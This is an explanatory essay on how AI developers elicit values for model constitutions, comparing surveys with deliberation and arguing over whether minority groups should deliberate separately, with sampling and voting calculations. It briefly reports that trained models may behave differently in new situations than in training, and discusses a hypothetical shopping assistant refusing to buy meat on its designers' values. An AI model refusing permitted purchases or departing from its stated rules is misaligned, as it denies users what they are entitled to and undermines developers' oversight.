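# Deliberative methods for eliciting the values that guide AI systems, and whether deliberation within minority groups changes the values found

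## What it means to elicit values for an AI system

Value elicitation means finding out from people which values or rules an AI system should follow. The systems are mostly chatbots and other assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train these models further so that their answers are useful and acceptable. Some developers publish the standards they train towards. Company staff write most of the text of these standards, but a few developers have also asked the public, through surveys, online votes or organised discussions. In one design, members of a minority group first talk among themselves, and the organisers then look for agreement with everyone else. The case for this design depends heavily on whether it finds values that a cross-section of the whole population would miss.

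### From a written principle to an answer

An AI system's constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or judge a model's behaviour. A shorter list is often called a "ruleset". The term "constitution" comes from Constitutional AI, a training technique that Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model drafts an answer to a request, then revises it to fit a principle drawn from the constitution. It repeats the revision several times with different principles, and the request and the last revision become a training example. In a later step, another model reads a request, some of the principles and two candidate answers, A and B. The probability it gives to A or to B becomes training data for a reward model, a network that learns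 to score answers. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Nobody has to look at each pair of answers, so people influence the chatbot mainly through the wording of the principles.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long explanatory document. Anthropic has its Claude models use the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and it can train later models on this material. OpenAI has a comparable text, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them on scenarios that cover as many of its assertions as possible.

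A model can also apply principles as it answers, without being retrained. *Reflect* (2026) proposes a method in which a model drafts an answer with the constitution in its context, checks the draft against each principle, criticises it and rewrites it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason over principles, using a different randomly drawn constitution for each training prompt, so that the finished model can apply a constitution that wasn't in its training. Methods like these should make it much easier to try out a particular group's ruleset. Neither they nor training can guarantee that a model will follow the rules. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may depart from the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

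### Why somebody has to choose

OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make, although it can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective criteria of success, such as mathematics.

Developers who do without a constitution still face this choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and still common method, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns from their comparisons. Where people disagree, the training has to resolve the disagreement somehow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that under idealised conditions the standard version ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours broadly acceptable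 answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The rule may be a good one, but because it follows from the mathematics of the method, developers can easily adopt it without noticing. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution raises the same problem, because somebody must combine people's views about the principles.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gave the standard account of what a good choice of values would look like. He argues that a machine can't learn values from human behaviour alone, since what people do doesn't prove what they ought to do, and somebody must still decide whose behaviour counts. Discovering the true moral theory wouldn't be enough either, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't convince the rest by evidence and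 argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore aims to find principles that people can accept as fair while they still disagree about morality.

Gabriel considers three ways of choosing principles for AI. The first is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. The third is to add up individual views fairly, or have people vote on principles and discuss them. All three have problems, and two that Gabriel raises matter a good deal for minorities. One is that people can agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. Everyone endorses "fairness", but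 some mean only an unbiased procedure while others also mean who gains and who loses. The other is that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may ask for little. Counting their stated wishes would then carry that disadvantage into the AI system. Gabriel leaves open which forum should decide and who should sit in it.

### A preference, a value and a rule

A single exchange with a chatbot shows how these three differ. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a public dataset. A user types a nonsense sentence, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other offers help, names the two words it cannot interpret and asks for more context. The annotator, a person paid to compare answers, chose the second reply.

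That choice is a preference: one option over another, in one case. It does not reveal its own reason. The chosen reply is longer and more precise, so a reader might infer that the annotator likes detail. The annotator's written explanation was about something else, the tone, and called the demand for English dismissive. Behind the preference, then, lies a value, a view of what is good or bad that reaches beyond the case, here something like openness towards a person who is hard to understand. A rule tells the model what to do in a type of situation: "When a message is unclear, ask about the unclear words, and do not tell the user to switch language." (The rule is an illustration and does not come from Bell and colleagues.)

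Constitutions contain both values and rules, and "principle" covers either. Much of the difficulty comes from the gap between them. OpenAI remarks that "Be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and its Spec has to cover conflicts between honesty and warmth by specifying that the model should be polite but not tell white lies. Rules are also incomplete. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) concedes that no document can anticipate every value that might come up across millions of daily conversations. People who only compare answers will also tend to leave some values unmentioned because, as Bell and colleagues point out, principles the model already follows and principles about rare but serious harm seldom come up in ordinary use.

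### Separate answers, and answers after discussion

The most direct way to ask people about their values is to question them one at a time and add up their answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested matters and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Spec. OpenAI notes that participants judged behaviour without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would need more time for deliberation. Collective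 Constitutional AI, in which participants proposed principles and voted on them, also added up separate answers.

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may revise their views before anyone records a result. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has collected hundreds of cases, distinguishes it from debate, where the aim is to win, from bargaining, where people trade concessions, and from dialogue, which seeks understanding and needs no decision. It also distinguishes deliberation from "opinion giving", where people state their views without having to learn about the issue or listen to others first. A survey is opinion giving in this sense. Deliberation often ends in a vote, which also counts individual views, but participants discuss the issue before voting.

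Much public deliberation takes place in mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who deliberate on a public question. Escobar and Elstub, in *Forms of Mini-Publics*, trace the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1989. Organisers commonly run the lottery in two stages, as the OECD describes. They invite a very large number of randomly chosen people, then draw from the volunteers a group that broadly resembles the public. This is population sampling, in which each group appears in about its share of the population, so a group that makes up 3% of a country gets about three seats in a hundred.

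Purposive sampling means choosing participants because they belong to a group of interest, whatever that group's share of the population. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes one example, a series of dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these dialogues might inform Claude's constitution. The participants were learned representatives of their traditions, and ordinary believers might well have expressed different views. STELA, a project in which members of minority groups discussed chatbot answers, also used purposive sampling.

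"Minority group" can mean a social group that is small in number within the population consulted, or one that has less power than others. People often confuse the two meanings. Women are about half of most populations, and in many places they are a minority only in the second sense. Within-group deliberation, which political scientists call "enclave deliberation", is deliberation among members of one social group with nobody else present.

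### How two consultations can find different values

Two consultations on the same question can produce different lists of values for four reasons: the organisers asked different people, the participants talked with each other in only one of the consultations, they talked with different people, or the organisers combined the answers differently. The lists can also differ in three ways. A new value may appear, a known value may gain or lose weight or drop out entirely, or a value that everybody had already named may get a more specific meaning.

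An invented example shows how each reason can work by itself. A town hall plans a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, school places and rubbish collection, and draws 100 residents by lottery. Ninety grew up speaking the town's main language, and ten are newcomers who learned it as adults. Each resident fills in a form at home, and a statement enters the chatbot's ruleset if more than half of the 100 approve it.

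| Statement | Approve, of 90 long-time residents | Approve, of 10 newcomers | Approve, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every user with respect | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| Keep answers short | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Do not comment on a user's language mistakes | 36 | 9 | 45 |

The statements about respect and brevity are included, and the statement about mistakes is left out. The 45 people who approved the statement about mistakes form an opinion group, a cluster of people who voted alike. Real consultations find such clusters from many votes at once. Four-fifths of this group's members are long-time residents. Nine in ten newcomers also belong to it, but an analyst who saw only the votes could not tell that.

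If the town instead invites 50 long-time residents and 50 newcomers, and both groups vote at the same rates as before, the statement about mistakes gets 20 approvals from the residents and 45 from the newcomers. With 65 approvals in all, it enters the ruleset. A known value has gained weight because the organisers invited a different mix of people, although nobody changed their mind or spoke to anyone.

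In another version of the example, the original hundred people spend an afternoon in discussion before the same private vote. They sit at ten tables, each with nine long-time residents and one newcomer. At several tables, somebody describes a short official answer that left out a deadline. People still want brevity, but the discussion has made that value more specific, and the statement they now approve reads "Keep answers short, and never leave out a deadline."

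In a second version, the people, the afternoon and the vote stay the same, but the ten newcomers sit together at one table. One of them mentions that her teenage son types her questions for her and so knows about her debts. At a mixed table she had kept quiet about this because she thought it was only her problem. Here two others are in the same situation, and the table writes a statement that nobody had proposed before: "People should be able to get help without a relative seeing the question." All hundred people vote on it, and 62 approve. Changing only who talked with whom has produced a new value.

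The last variation uses the forms in the table again, with no discussion, but requires more than half of each group to approve a statement. This is a cross-group agreement rule, a formula that accepts or ranks a statement by its support within each group instead of its total support. The rule gives the newcomers a veto. "Keep answers short" now fails because only 3 of the 10 newcomers want it, although 75 of the 100 people overall do. The statement about mistakes, which nine newcomers want, still fails, this time because too few long-time residents support it.

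The counting rule can change the result even when nobody has divided the voters into groups. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters each rank three options, A, B and C, and each option wins under a different rule. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

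The town and the woman with the teenage son are invented, so they can't show whether real newcomers would say more at a table of their own. That takes evidence, which is harder to get than it looks. A consultation that recruits a minority on purpose, has its members deliberate, seats them apart and applies a cross-group rule differs from an ordinary population survey in all four respects. If it finds a value that the survey missed, the cause could be the separate table, the larger number of newcomers or simply the afternoon of discussion. To tell these apart, a study would need to compare the two seating plans with the same kind of people, the same amount of time and the same vote, changing only who sits together. It would also need enough tables that one talkative person couldn't decide the outcome. The questions would have to be the same too, since OpenAI says the prompts it selected for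 its own survey shaped the feedback.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a new value. If the town's first form had included "Protect users' privacy", one analyst could treat the statement about relatives as a more specific version of that value. Another could call it a new value, arguing that hardly anyone who ticked "privacy" was thinking of their own family.

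## Why deliberate, and why let minorities deliberate separately

A survey costs less than an assembly and reaches far more people, so anyone who wants an AI developer to pay for discussion has to show that it adds something, and those who want minorities to meet on their own need a further argument. Political philosophers developed arguments for both, mostly between the 1980s and 2000, with laws and moral norms in mind. These arguments start from different premises and would require different things of a company choosing values for a model.

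### Why discussion might make a rule legitimate

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas starts from Immanuel Kant's test for moral rules, under which people should act only on principles that they could will as a law for everyone. A person can apply this test alone by imagining everyone else's situation. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that this works only if people lead fairly similar lives. Where their lives differ, he argues, each person has to examine a proposed rule from their own understanding of themselves and the world, and they have to do this together in a real conversation.

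Habermas then imagines people who no longer share a religion or a way of life. They still think reasons can settle moral conflicts, and they don't want to use force or compromise instead. They try to agree on what a good life is, and fail. All they still have in common is that they are deliberating, so a standard they can all accept has to come from the practice of deliberation itself. Habermas's discourse principle, (D), holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. His principle of universalisation, (U), specifies that they would be accepting the foreseeable consequences and side effects, for each person's interests and values, of everybody following the norm. They must accept these jointly, without coercion and for reasons, so a deal that each side signs because it gains doesn't count. Habermas included values alongside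 interests in (U) to stop the discussion from marginalising any person's or group's worldview.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the rules for such a discourse, which Habermas borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Everyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No internal or external coercion may prevent them from doing so. The ban on internal coercion matters for minorities. In the town hall example, nobody forbade the woman with the teenage son to speak at the mixed table, yet she said nothing about him. Whether the discussion met the rule depends on what counts as internal coercion.

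For AI values, Habermas's standard would require a developer to let the people affected by a model's rules discuss those rules with each other and challenge the developer's list of questions. OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people would not meet this standard however many people took part, because no participant had to answer another's reasons. However, a discussion among everyone affected by a chatbot used worldwide is impossible. Habermas accepts that participants may speak for people who are absent, but critics object that if a small group may imagine what everyone else would say, the procedure hardly differs from Kant's solitary test. Critics and nearly all of Habermas's followers also reject his attempt to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse, and he came to present (U) as a hypothesis. A developer could still use (U) to question a proposed rule, but couldn't cite it as proof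 that a consultation had produced valid norms.

Habermas's later political theory is more practicable. Parliament makes the decisions, influenced by discussion in an informal public sphere of associations, media and everyday talk, and fair compromises are allowed. The political theorist William Scheuerman complains that Habermas never explains where in these institutions opinion turns into power. One could make the same complaint about a company that runs a public consultation but doesn't say how the results will enter the training document.

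The American philosopher Joshua Cohen made equality and power more central. Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, describes an association whose members justify its terms to each other "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in the philosopher Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative Democracy*). Members regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that these provide a framework for free public deliberation. Cohen's ideal procedure stipulates that there are no differences in power, and real procedures must come close enough to this for people to trust that reasoning will decide the outcome. According to Cohen, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), participants therefore need free expression and association, and must not be able to walk away from the result. His example is a firm that can move its investments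 elsewhere at little cost, and so is unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoned deliberation with its workers about labour standards.

An AI company that consults the public but may ignore the answer has the same kind of exit. On Cohen's argument, good conversation isn't enough, and the company would have to commit itself in some way beforehand. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, mention several cases in which public administrators did this by agreeing in advance to carry out a mini-public's recommendations.

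### What Rawls would ask, and of whom

John Rawls, whose overlapping consensus Gabriel considered as a source of principles for AI, did not expect discussion to bring people's moral outlooks together. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) treats their diversity as permanent under free institutions, since only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society in agreement on one religion or philosophy. He therefore looks for a limited conception of justice, covering only political institutions, that people with opposing doctrines can each support on their own moral grounds. This overlapping consensus differs from a truce, or *modus vivendi*, which people keep because it suits their current interests. The difference matters a great deal to a minority, because a truce protects it only as long as the majority finds peace convenient.

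In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) adds a rule about the reasons that people may give one another. Under the criterion of reciprocity, people who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably agree to them freely and as equals, rather than "under the pressure of an inferior political or social position". Rawls illustrates this with Michael Servetus, whom the reformer John Calvin wanted to burn at the stake for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but Calvin had none that Servetus, as a free and equal citizen, might also have accepted. Once people reason in this way, Rawls regards a law that a majority supports as legitimate, even if some citizens think another law more reasonable. This standard is much easier to meet than (U), and a consultation that ends in a vote could meet it.

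By Rawls's own account, though, this rule does not cover most AI constitutions. It binds judges, officials and candidates for office when they deal with constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but not the "background culture" of associations and media, where people may reason from any doctrine they like. A private company's instructions to its chatbot seem to belong to that background culture. To extend the rule to AI constitutions, one would have to argue that AI systems have become part of what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. That argument is easier to make for a system that decides who gets benefits than for a writing assistant.

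If the extension holds, it also suggests how to divide the work between separate and joint meetings. Members of a religious minority could discuss a chatbot among themselves entirely in terms of their faith, as people do throughout the background culture. When they propose a rule to everyone else, they would owe reasons that do not depend on sharing that faith. Rawls doesn't want to fix the list of acceptable public reasons permanently, because then "the claims of groups or interests arising from social change might be repressed". He leaves open how a group finds words for a new claim.

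### Why a single mixed forum might fall short

Habermas, Cohen and Rawls all assume that participants deal with each other as equals. The usual case for a mini-public needs that assumption too. In Fishkin and Mansbridge's account, a representative sample that deliberates under good conditions should reach the conclusions the whole population would reach by deliberating under similar conditions. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton, two critics in the same collection, reply that "inequality is always in the room". If the better-off participants dominate, the conclusions will reproduce the inequality and won't represent what the others think.

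The American philosopher Nancy Fraser had already gone further in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), which criticises Habermas's early historical work. Habermas described a public sphere where people of different rank could set their status aside and talk as if they were equals. Fraser argues that this pretence leaves the differences in place and makes them harder to mention, usually to the advantage of those of higher rank. Her alternative is "subaltern counterpublics", spaces where "members of subordinated social groups invent and circulate counter discourses" and so develop their own interpretations of their identities, interests and needs. Her main example is the feminist movement in the late twentieth-century United States, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women there came up with terms such as "sexual harassment" and "the double shift", then used them in arguments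 with the wider public.

Fraser's argument depends on the premise that people partly discover what they need by talking, and that they do this better without the dominant group in the room. If people arrived with their needs fully worked out, a mixed forum with a good chairperson and enough seats for the minority would be enough. If she is right, separate meetings should produce new content, not only more confident speakers. This is an empirical prediction, and we can't tell from examples of a social movement that lasted for decades whether an afternoon at a separate table would have a similar effect.

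Many deliberative theorists have accepted much of this. A chapter in *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* names four of Fraser's ideas that have become established among them, including the attention to inequality and the replacement of one public sphere by several competing ones. Another is that people may bring self-interest into deliberation as long as fairness and rights constrain it. This matters a lot in a consultation on chatbots, where a group's most useful contribution may be "this would hurt us". Fraser writes that some counterpublics are explicitly antidemocratic, and that others that mean well still exclude and marginalise people informally. But she argues that counterpublics widen debate, because people must now defend assumptions that nobody had questioned. A separate meeting could therefore add a value to the list under discussion, but that would not show that the value belongs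 in a constitution.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge reached a similar position by starting from the fact that democracies coerce people. A vote forces the losers to comply, and since no actual procedure is perfectly fair, some of them will have been wronged. In a 1996 essay, Mansbridge argued that they need protected spaces in which to rework their ideas and decide whether to keep fighting. She also saw that people who talk only to each other may stop hearing anyone else, so she proposed that they go back and forth between the protected space, where they can explore an idea among people who encourage them, and less friendly company, where they have to test it.

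Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, extend this reasoning from social movements to organised consultations. They point out that established institutions already include separate meetings. Legislators form caucuses, and Mansbridge found that townspeople develop their arguments in like-minded groups before bringing a proposal to a town meeting. They add that many public hearings already work as enclaves for the advantaged. If so, an organiser who rules out separate meetings for the disadvantaged leaves only the advantaged with a place to prepare. *Deliberative Systems*, edited by Mansbridge and John Parkinson, generalises the point by applying democratic and deliberative standards to a whole system whose parts do different work. A closed meeting can then be acceptable even though it is not inclusive by itself, provided that its results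 reach a forum open to others.

### What members of a group share

Advocates of separate deliberation now mostly rely on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of what makes several people a group. She argues that people in similar positions in society share a social perspective. Young, as quoted by Abdullah and colleagues, defines this perspective by the questions, experiences and assumptions "with which reasoning begins, rather than the conclusions drawn". People who share a perspective may still differ in their interests, their beliefs and the policies they want.

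Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a long-established African-American newspaper whose readers share a way of looking at events but disagree about what to do. The *Courier* concentrates on events and institutions in which Black people are the main actors, and covers other news from angles that matter particularly to Black readers. But its opinion pages range from libertarian to socialist and from economic separatism to integration.

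The newcomers in the town hall example would have a perspective in this sense. All ten have written to an official in a language they learned as adults, so they can see that a chatbot's reaction to mistakes is an issue, which most long-time residents may never have considered. One newcomer might want corrections to learn from, while another might find them humiliating. On Young's account, the people at the separate table need to raise the question and gather the relevant experiences, but they don't need to agree. A report saying that "newcomers value not being corrected" would therefore present a shared perspective as a shared conclusion and leave out the newcomer who wanted corrections.

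### Values that people hold but do not state

Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers, and distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, listeners take a speaker less seriously because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an important part of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their group had little part in shaping the concepts that society shares.

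One of Fricker's cases shows how this bears on separate meetings. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for her reason for leaving, so she called it personal and lost the claim. Women who met to discuss her case found that they all had similar stories, and they settled on the term "sexual harassment". Even a well-sampled survey of Cornell's staff the year before could hardly have asked about sexual harassment.

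John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2025) have added a third form, "expressive" epistemic injustice. Poama, Wagenaar and Bloks, in *Multiple Infra-Mini-Publics?*, describe it as a situation in which the values or beliefs of a person or group systematically fail to appear in preferences and decisions, including that group's own. This is hard to detect in a survey, because respondents answer sincerely and their answers are counted correctly. Suppose that a newcomer cares deeply about managing her own affairs, but ticks "yes" to a chatbot feature that lets a relative handle the account, because relatives have always handled such things and no alternative occurs to her. Her preference about the chatbot does not follow from what she wants. This differs from the adaptation that worried Gabriel, because she wants just as much as before.

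To find such a mismatch, researchers have to ask about values and preferences separately, then judge whether the two fit. This judgement is risky because a researcher who tells a group that its stated wishes are not its real ones may be replacing the group's view with their own. The newcomer might have a good reason for trusting her relatives that the questionnaire didn't cover. It would be better evidence if people changed the preference themselves after discussion and explained the change by a value they had named beforehand. Even this wouldn't be conclusive if they all belonged to one group, because like-minded people can also push each other towards more extreme views.

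Poama and colleagues propose splitting a mini-public into smaller groups, which all deliberate on the same question before the full body ranks the options and decides. They argue that this reduces opportunities for epistemic injustice, especially the expressive kind. But the smaller groups need not consist of minority members only. If the organisers of the town's assembly divided a hundred people at random among ten tables, most newcomers would sit with at most one or two other newcomers. The case for a separate newcomers' table also needs Fraser's premise that it matters who else is in the group, or Young's that people in the same position can understand each other's experience more easily.

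### Objections to grouping people

An organiser who invites people as members of a minority may encourage them to think and speak as members of it. Someone who came as a parent or a nurse then becomes a representative of "the disabled" for the day. The standard reply is Young's distinction, in which the organiser assumes that participants share some experience but leaves their conclusions open. Abdullah and colleagues draw from it the practical rule that organisers should not sort participants by their prior opinions, since deliberation is supposed to let them re-examine those opinions. The rule would allow a table for people who use screen readers, but not one for people who already oppose chatbots in public services. This answers the objection in theory, but participants may still feel that they should present a united front. It also does nothing for minorities within the minority, to whom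 Fraser's remark about informal exclusion also applies.

Someone must also decide which groups should deliberate separately. Abdullah and colleagues base their criteria on three kinds of disempowerment. People are *politically* disempowered when political or economic conditions work against their taking part equally, when they have a weaker voice, or when government consistently responds less to their interests. They are *situationally* disempowered when they are in a weak position on the issue at hand, whatever their general status. For example, even the most affluent American teenagers have little power over rules on speech in schools. People are *deliberatively* disempowered when the discussion itself puts them at a disadvantage, for instance because it takes place in an unfamiliar language or rewards abstract and combative argument.

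The situational category is the most useful for AI, because a system can disadvantage people who don't appear on any ordinary list of minorities, such as people whose names a program keeps rejecting. But the category also makes the number of possible groups practically unlimited, so an organiser with a limited budget has to choose among them, and that choice is a value judgement nobody has deliberated on. Peter describes a general dilemma of this kind. A theory that builds a demanding idea of equality into the procedure settles in advance many questions that people were meant to discuss, but one that requires only formal equality does too little to make participation equal in practice. Abdullah and colleagues reduce the difficulty by treating disempowerment as a matter of history, situation and comparison with others, so that no group has the label permanently. An organiser could also let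 people propose groups and publish the reasons for refusing any, but neither approach removes the initial choice.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues against the aim of reaching consensus. In her "agonistic" theory, developed around 2000, conflict is a permanent part of politics, and any apparent consensus is a temporary settlement that reflects who has power and leaves somebody out. In her view, a good democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them, rather than trying to reason conflict away. On this view, a company that announced "the values we all share" would be concealing that some people's values had been excluded.

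Deliberative theorists can reply that they expect less agreement than Mouffe supposes. This is plainly true of Rawls, who assumes that the deepest disagreements will last and that citizens will go on voting against each other. Fraser's competing publics are also fairly close to Mouffe's adversaries, so an agonist need not object to separate minority meetings. The objection is stronger against the later step in which organisers look for statements that every group accepts, because that step tends to drop exactly the statements that groups fight about. Still, a model has to respond somehow when a user asks about a contested matter, and even a refusal is a response, so developers must still decide how it should respond. Mouffe's argument gives them a reason to publish the statements that failed, along with who wanted them, and to treat the current text as open to challenge.

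### Whether experts should choose instead

A developer could avoid all these difficulties by asking specialists in ethics. Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, notes that deliberation and democracy are not guaranteed to go together, and that in the worst case one might have to choose between them. A small panel of philosophers could easily deliberate better than a random sample of the public.

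Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what defenders of democratic procedures would have to prove against this alternative, which they call "epistocratic". They separate the technical problem of making a system follow norms from the normative problem of choosing the norms. They argue that techniques such as Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback address the technical problem and would work equally well with norms from experts or from the public. The result from Halpern and colleagues complicates this a little, since the standard feedback method also combines people's preferences by a particular voting rule. The case for democracy starts from the reasonable disagreement that Gabriel described and from doubt about whether there is a single right answer. Because of both, nobody can simply prove a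 system's rules correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap", and democrats hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say.

Some democrats argue that the public would choose better rules. People may know their own good better than experts do, and experts may have biases that disadvantage certain groups. Steingrüber and Baum reply that somebody would have to estimate that risk of bias and show that the public does not run it too. Others rely on Condorcet's jury theorem. If $n$ people (an odd number) vote independently between two options and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

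$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When $p$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $p=0.6$, the majority is right about 75% of the time among 11 voters and about 98% among 101. Steingrüber and Baum object that real voters are seldom independent or reliably competent, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. They add that experts could vote among themselves, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is one of the things in doubt.

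When $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With $p=0.4$, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. This matters for minorities because if most voters misjudge something they have never experienced, such as what it is like to depend on a relative's help with official letters, a larger sample of the same population makes the error more likely. Hearing from people who have had the experience might raise $p$. But discussion also makes votes less independent, so the theorem can't show that deliberation improves the result overall.

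Steingrüber and Baum find an argument from coercion more promising. If an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because of its designers' values, the designers may be imposing those values on the user. To make this a case for democracy, its defenders must show that a system's norms can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it. All four claims face objections. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. Experts may be able to justify their choices with decision rules designed for moral uncertainty, for example by weighting each moral theory by how credible it is and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Democratic procedures themselves depend on norms, such as equal votes, that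 some people might reasonably reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate a system, in which case somebody has to add further rules, which are again coercive.

The case for a democratic procedure is thus strongest where people can't avoid a system because it has become the standard way to do something they need to do. Steingrüber and Baum suggest preventing such dependence by keeping several differently aligned systems available. But leaving is not equally easy for everyone. A long-time resident who dislikes the town's chatbot can phone the benefits office, but a newcomer who can't follow a phone call in the town's language may have no real alternative, so the same system could coerce one and not the other. The argument from coercion would then support giving some groups a stronger claim to be heard than their numbers alone would give them, based on their dependence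 on the system, not their identity.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and that a mixture may be best in at least some contexts, together with safeguards against AI monopolies. They leave open how to divide the work, but they break the choice of norms into three tasks, any of which could go to experts, the public or both: identifying the reasons that bear on a case, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. The arguments from Fraser, Young and Fricker mostly concern the first task. They give reason to expect that the newcomers, deliberating at their own table, would notice a consideration that the experts and the other residents had missed. But the newcomers have no special authority on how heavily it should weigh against the other residents' wish for short answers.

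## What a population sample captures and what it misses

An organiser might want to use a sample of people to estimate how common a known value is, such as the share of residents who want short answers from the town's chatbot, or to discover a value that nobody has listed yet. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly distinguishes, for AI training data, between finding out which "axes" matter to people, such as factuality or religious bias, and finding out where people stand on an axis that researchers have already chosen.

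A random sample gives good estimates of a whole population's views. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, however large the country is. But if a minority makes up 2% of the population, only about 20 of the 1,000 will belong to it, and the margin for them is up to 22 points. With a margin that wide, it would be hard to tell whether a third or half of the minority wants short answers from an AI system.

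Discovering which concerns people hold doesn't require this precision, because a concern gets on the list if even one person who holds it is present and mentions it.

### Who sits at a random table

Suppose an organiser draws people at random from a large population and divides them, again at random, into discussion groups of ten. If a minority makes up a share $s$ of the population, a group contains exactly $k$ of its members with probability

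$$\binom{10}{k}s^k(1-s)^{10-k}.$$

The table gives results for minorities of two sizes. The smaller is close to the Indigenous share of Australia's population in 2001, when the organisers of a deliberative poll on reconciliation recruited extra Indigenous participants. The larger is close to the Black share of the US population.

| Minority's share of the population | Groups with no member | Groups with one member | Groups with two or more |
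|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 17% | under 2% |
| 13% | 25% | 37% | 38% |

If a minority makes up 2% of the population, about four in five groups would discuss the chatbot with none of its members present. Each member who does attend would have an 83% chance of being the only one in their group, compared with 29% for a member of the larger minority. There is evidence that people speak less when they are the only member of their minority in a group.

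A strict population sample of 100 people contains about two members of the smaller minority, too few for a table of their own. An organiser who wants ten at a separate table has to invite about 500 people or recruit members of that minority deliberately. The usual method is *oversampling*, which means including a group in a higher proportion than its share of the population.

### A simple model of discovery

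The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. Suppose that a share $q$ of a minority holds a concern that nobody else would raise. Each holder who attends voices it with probability $v$, independently of the others, and $m$ members of the minority attend. A given member then raises the concern with probability $qv$, and all of them fail to raise it with probability $(1-qv)^m$, so

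$$P(\text{the concern surfaces})=1-(1-qv)^m.$$

Suppose a fifth of the minority holds the concern ($q=0.2$) and each holder who attends has a 30% chance of voicing it ($v=0.3$). If ten members attend, someone raises the concern 46% of the time. If only two attend, as in the population sample of 100, this falls to 12%. If ten attend and each holder has a 90% chance of speaking ($v=0.9$), it rises to 86%.

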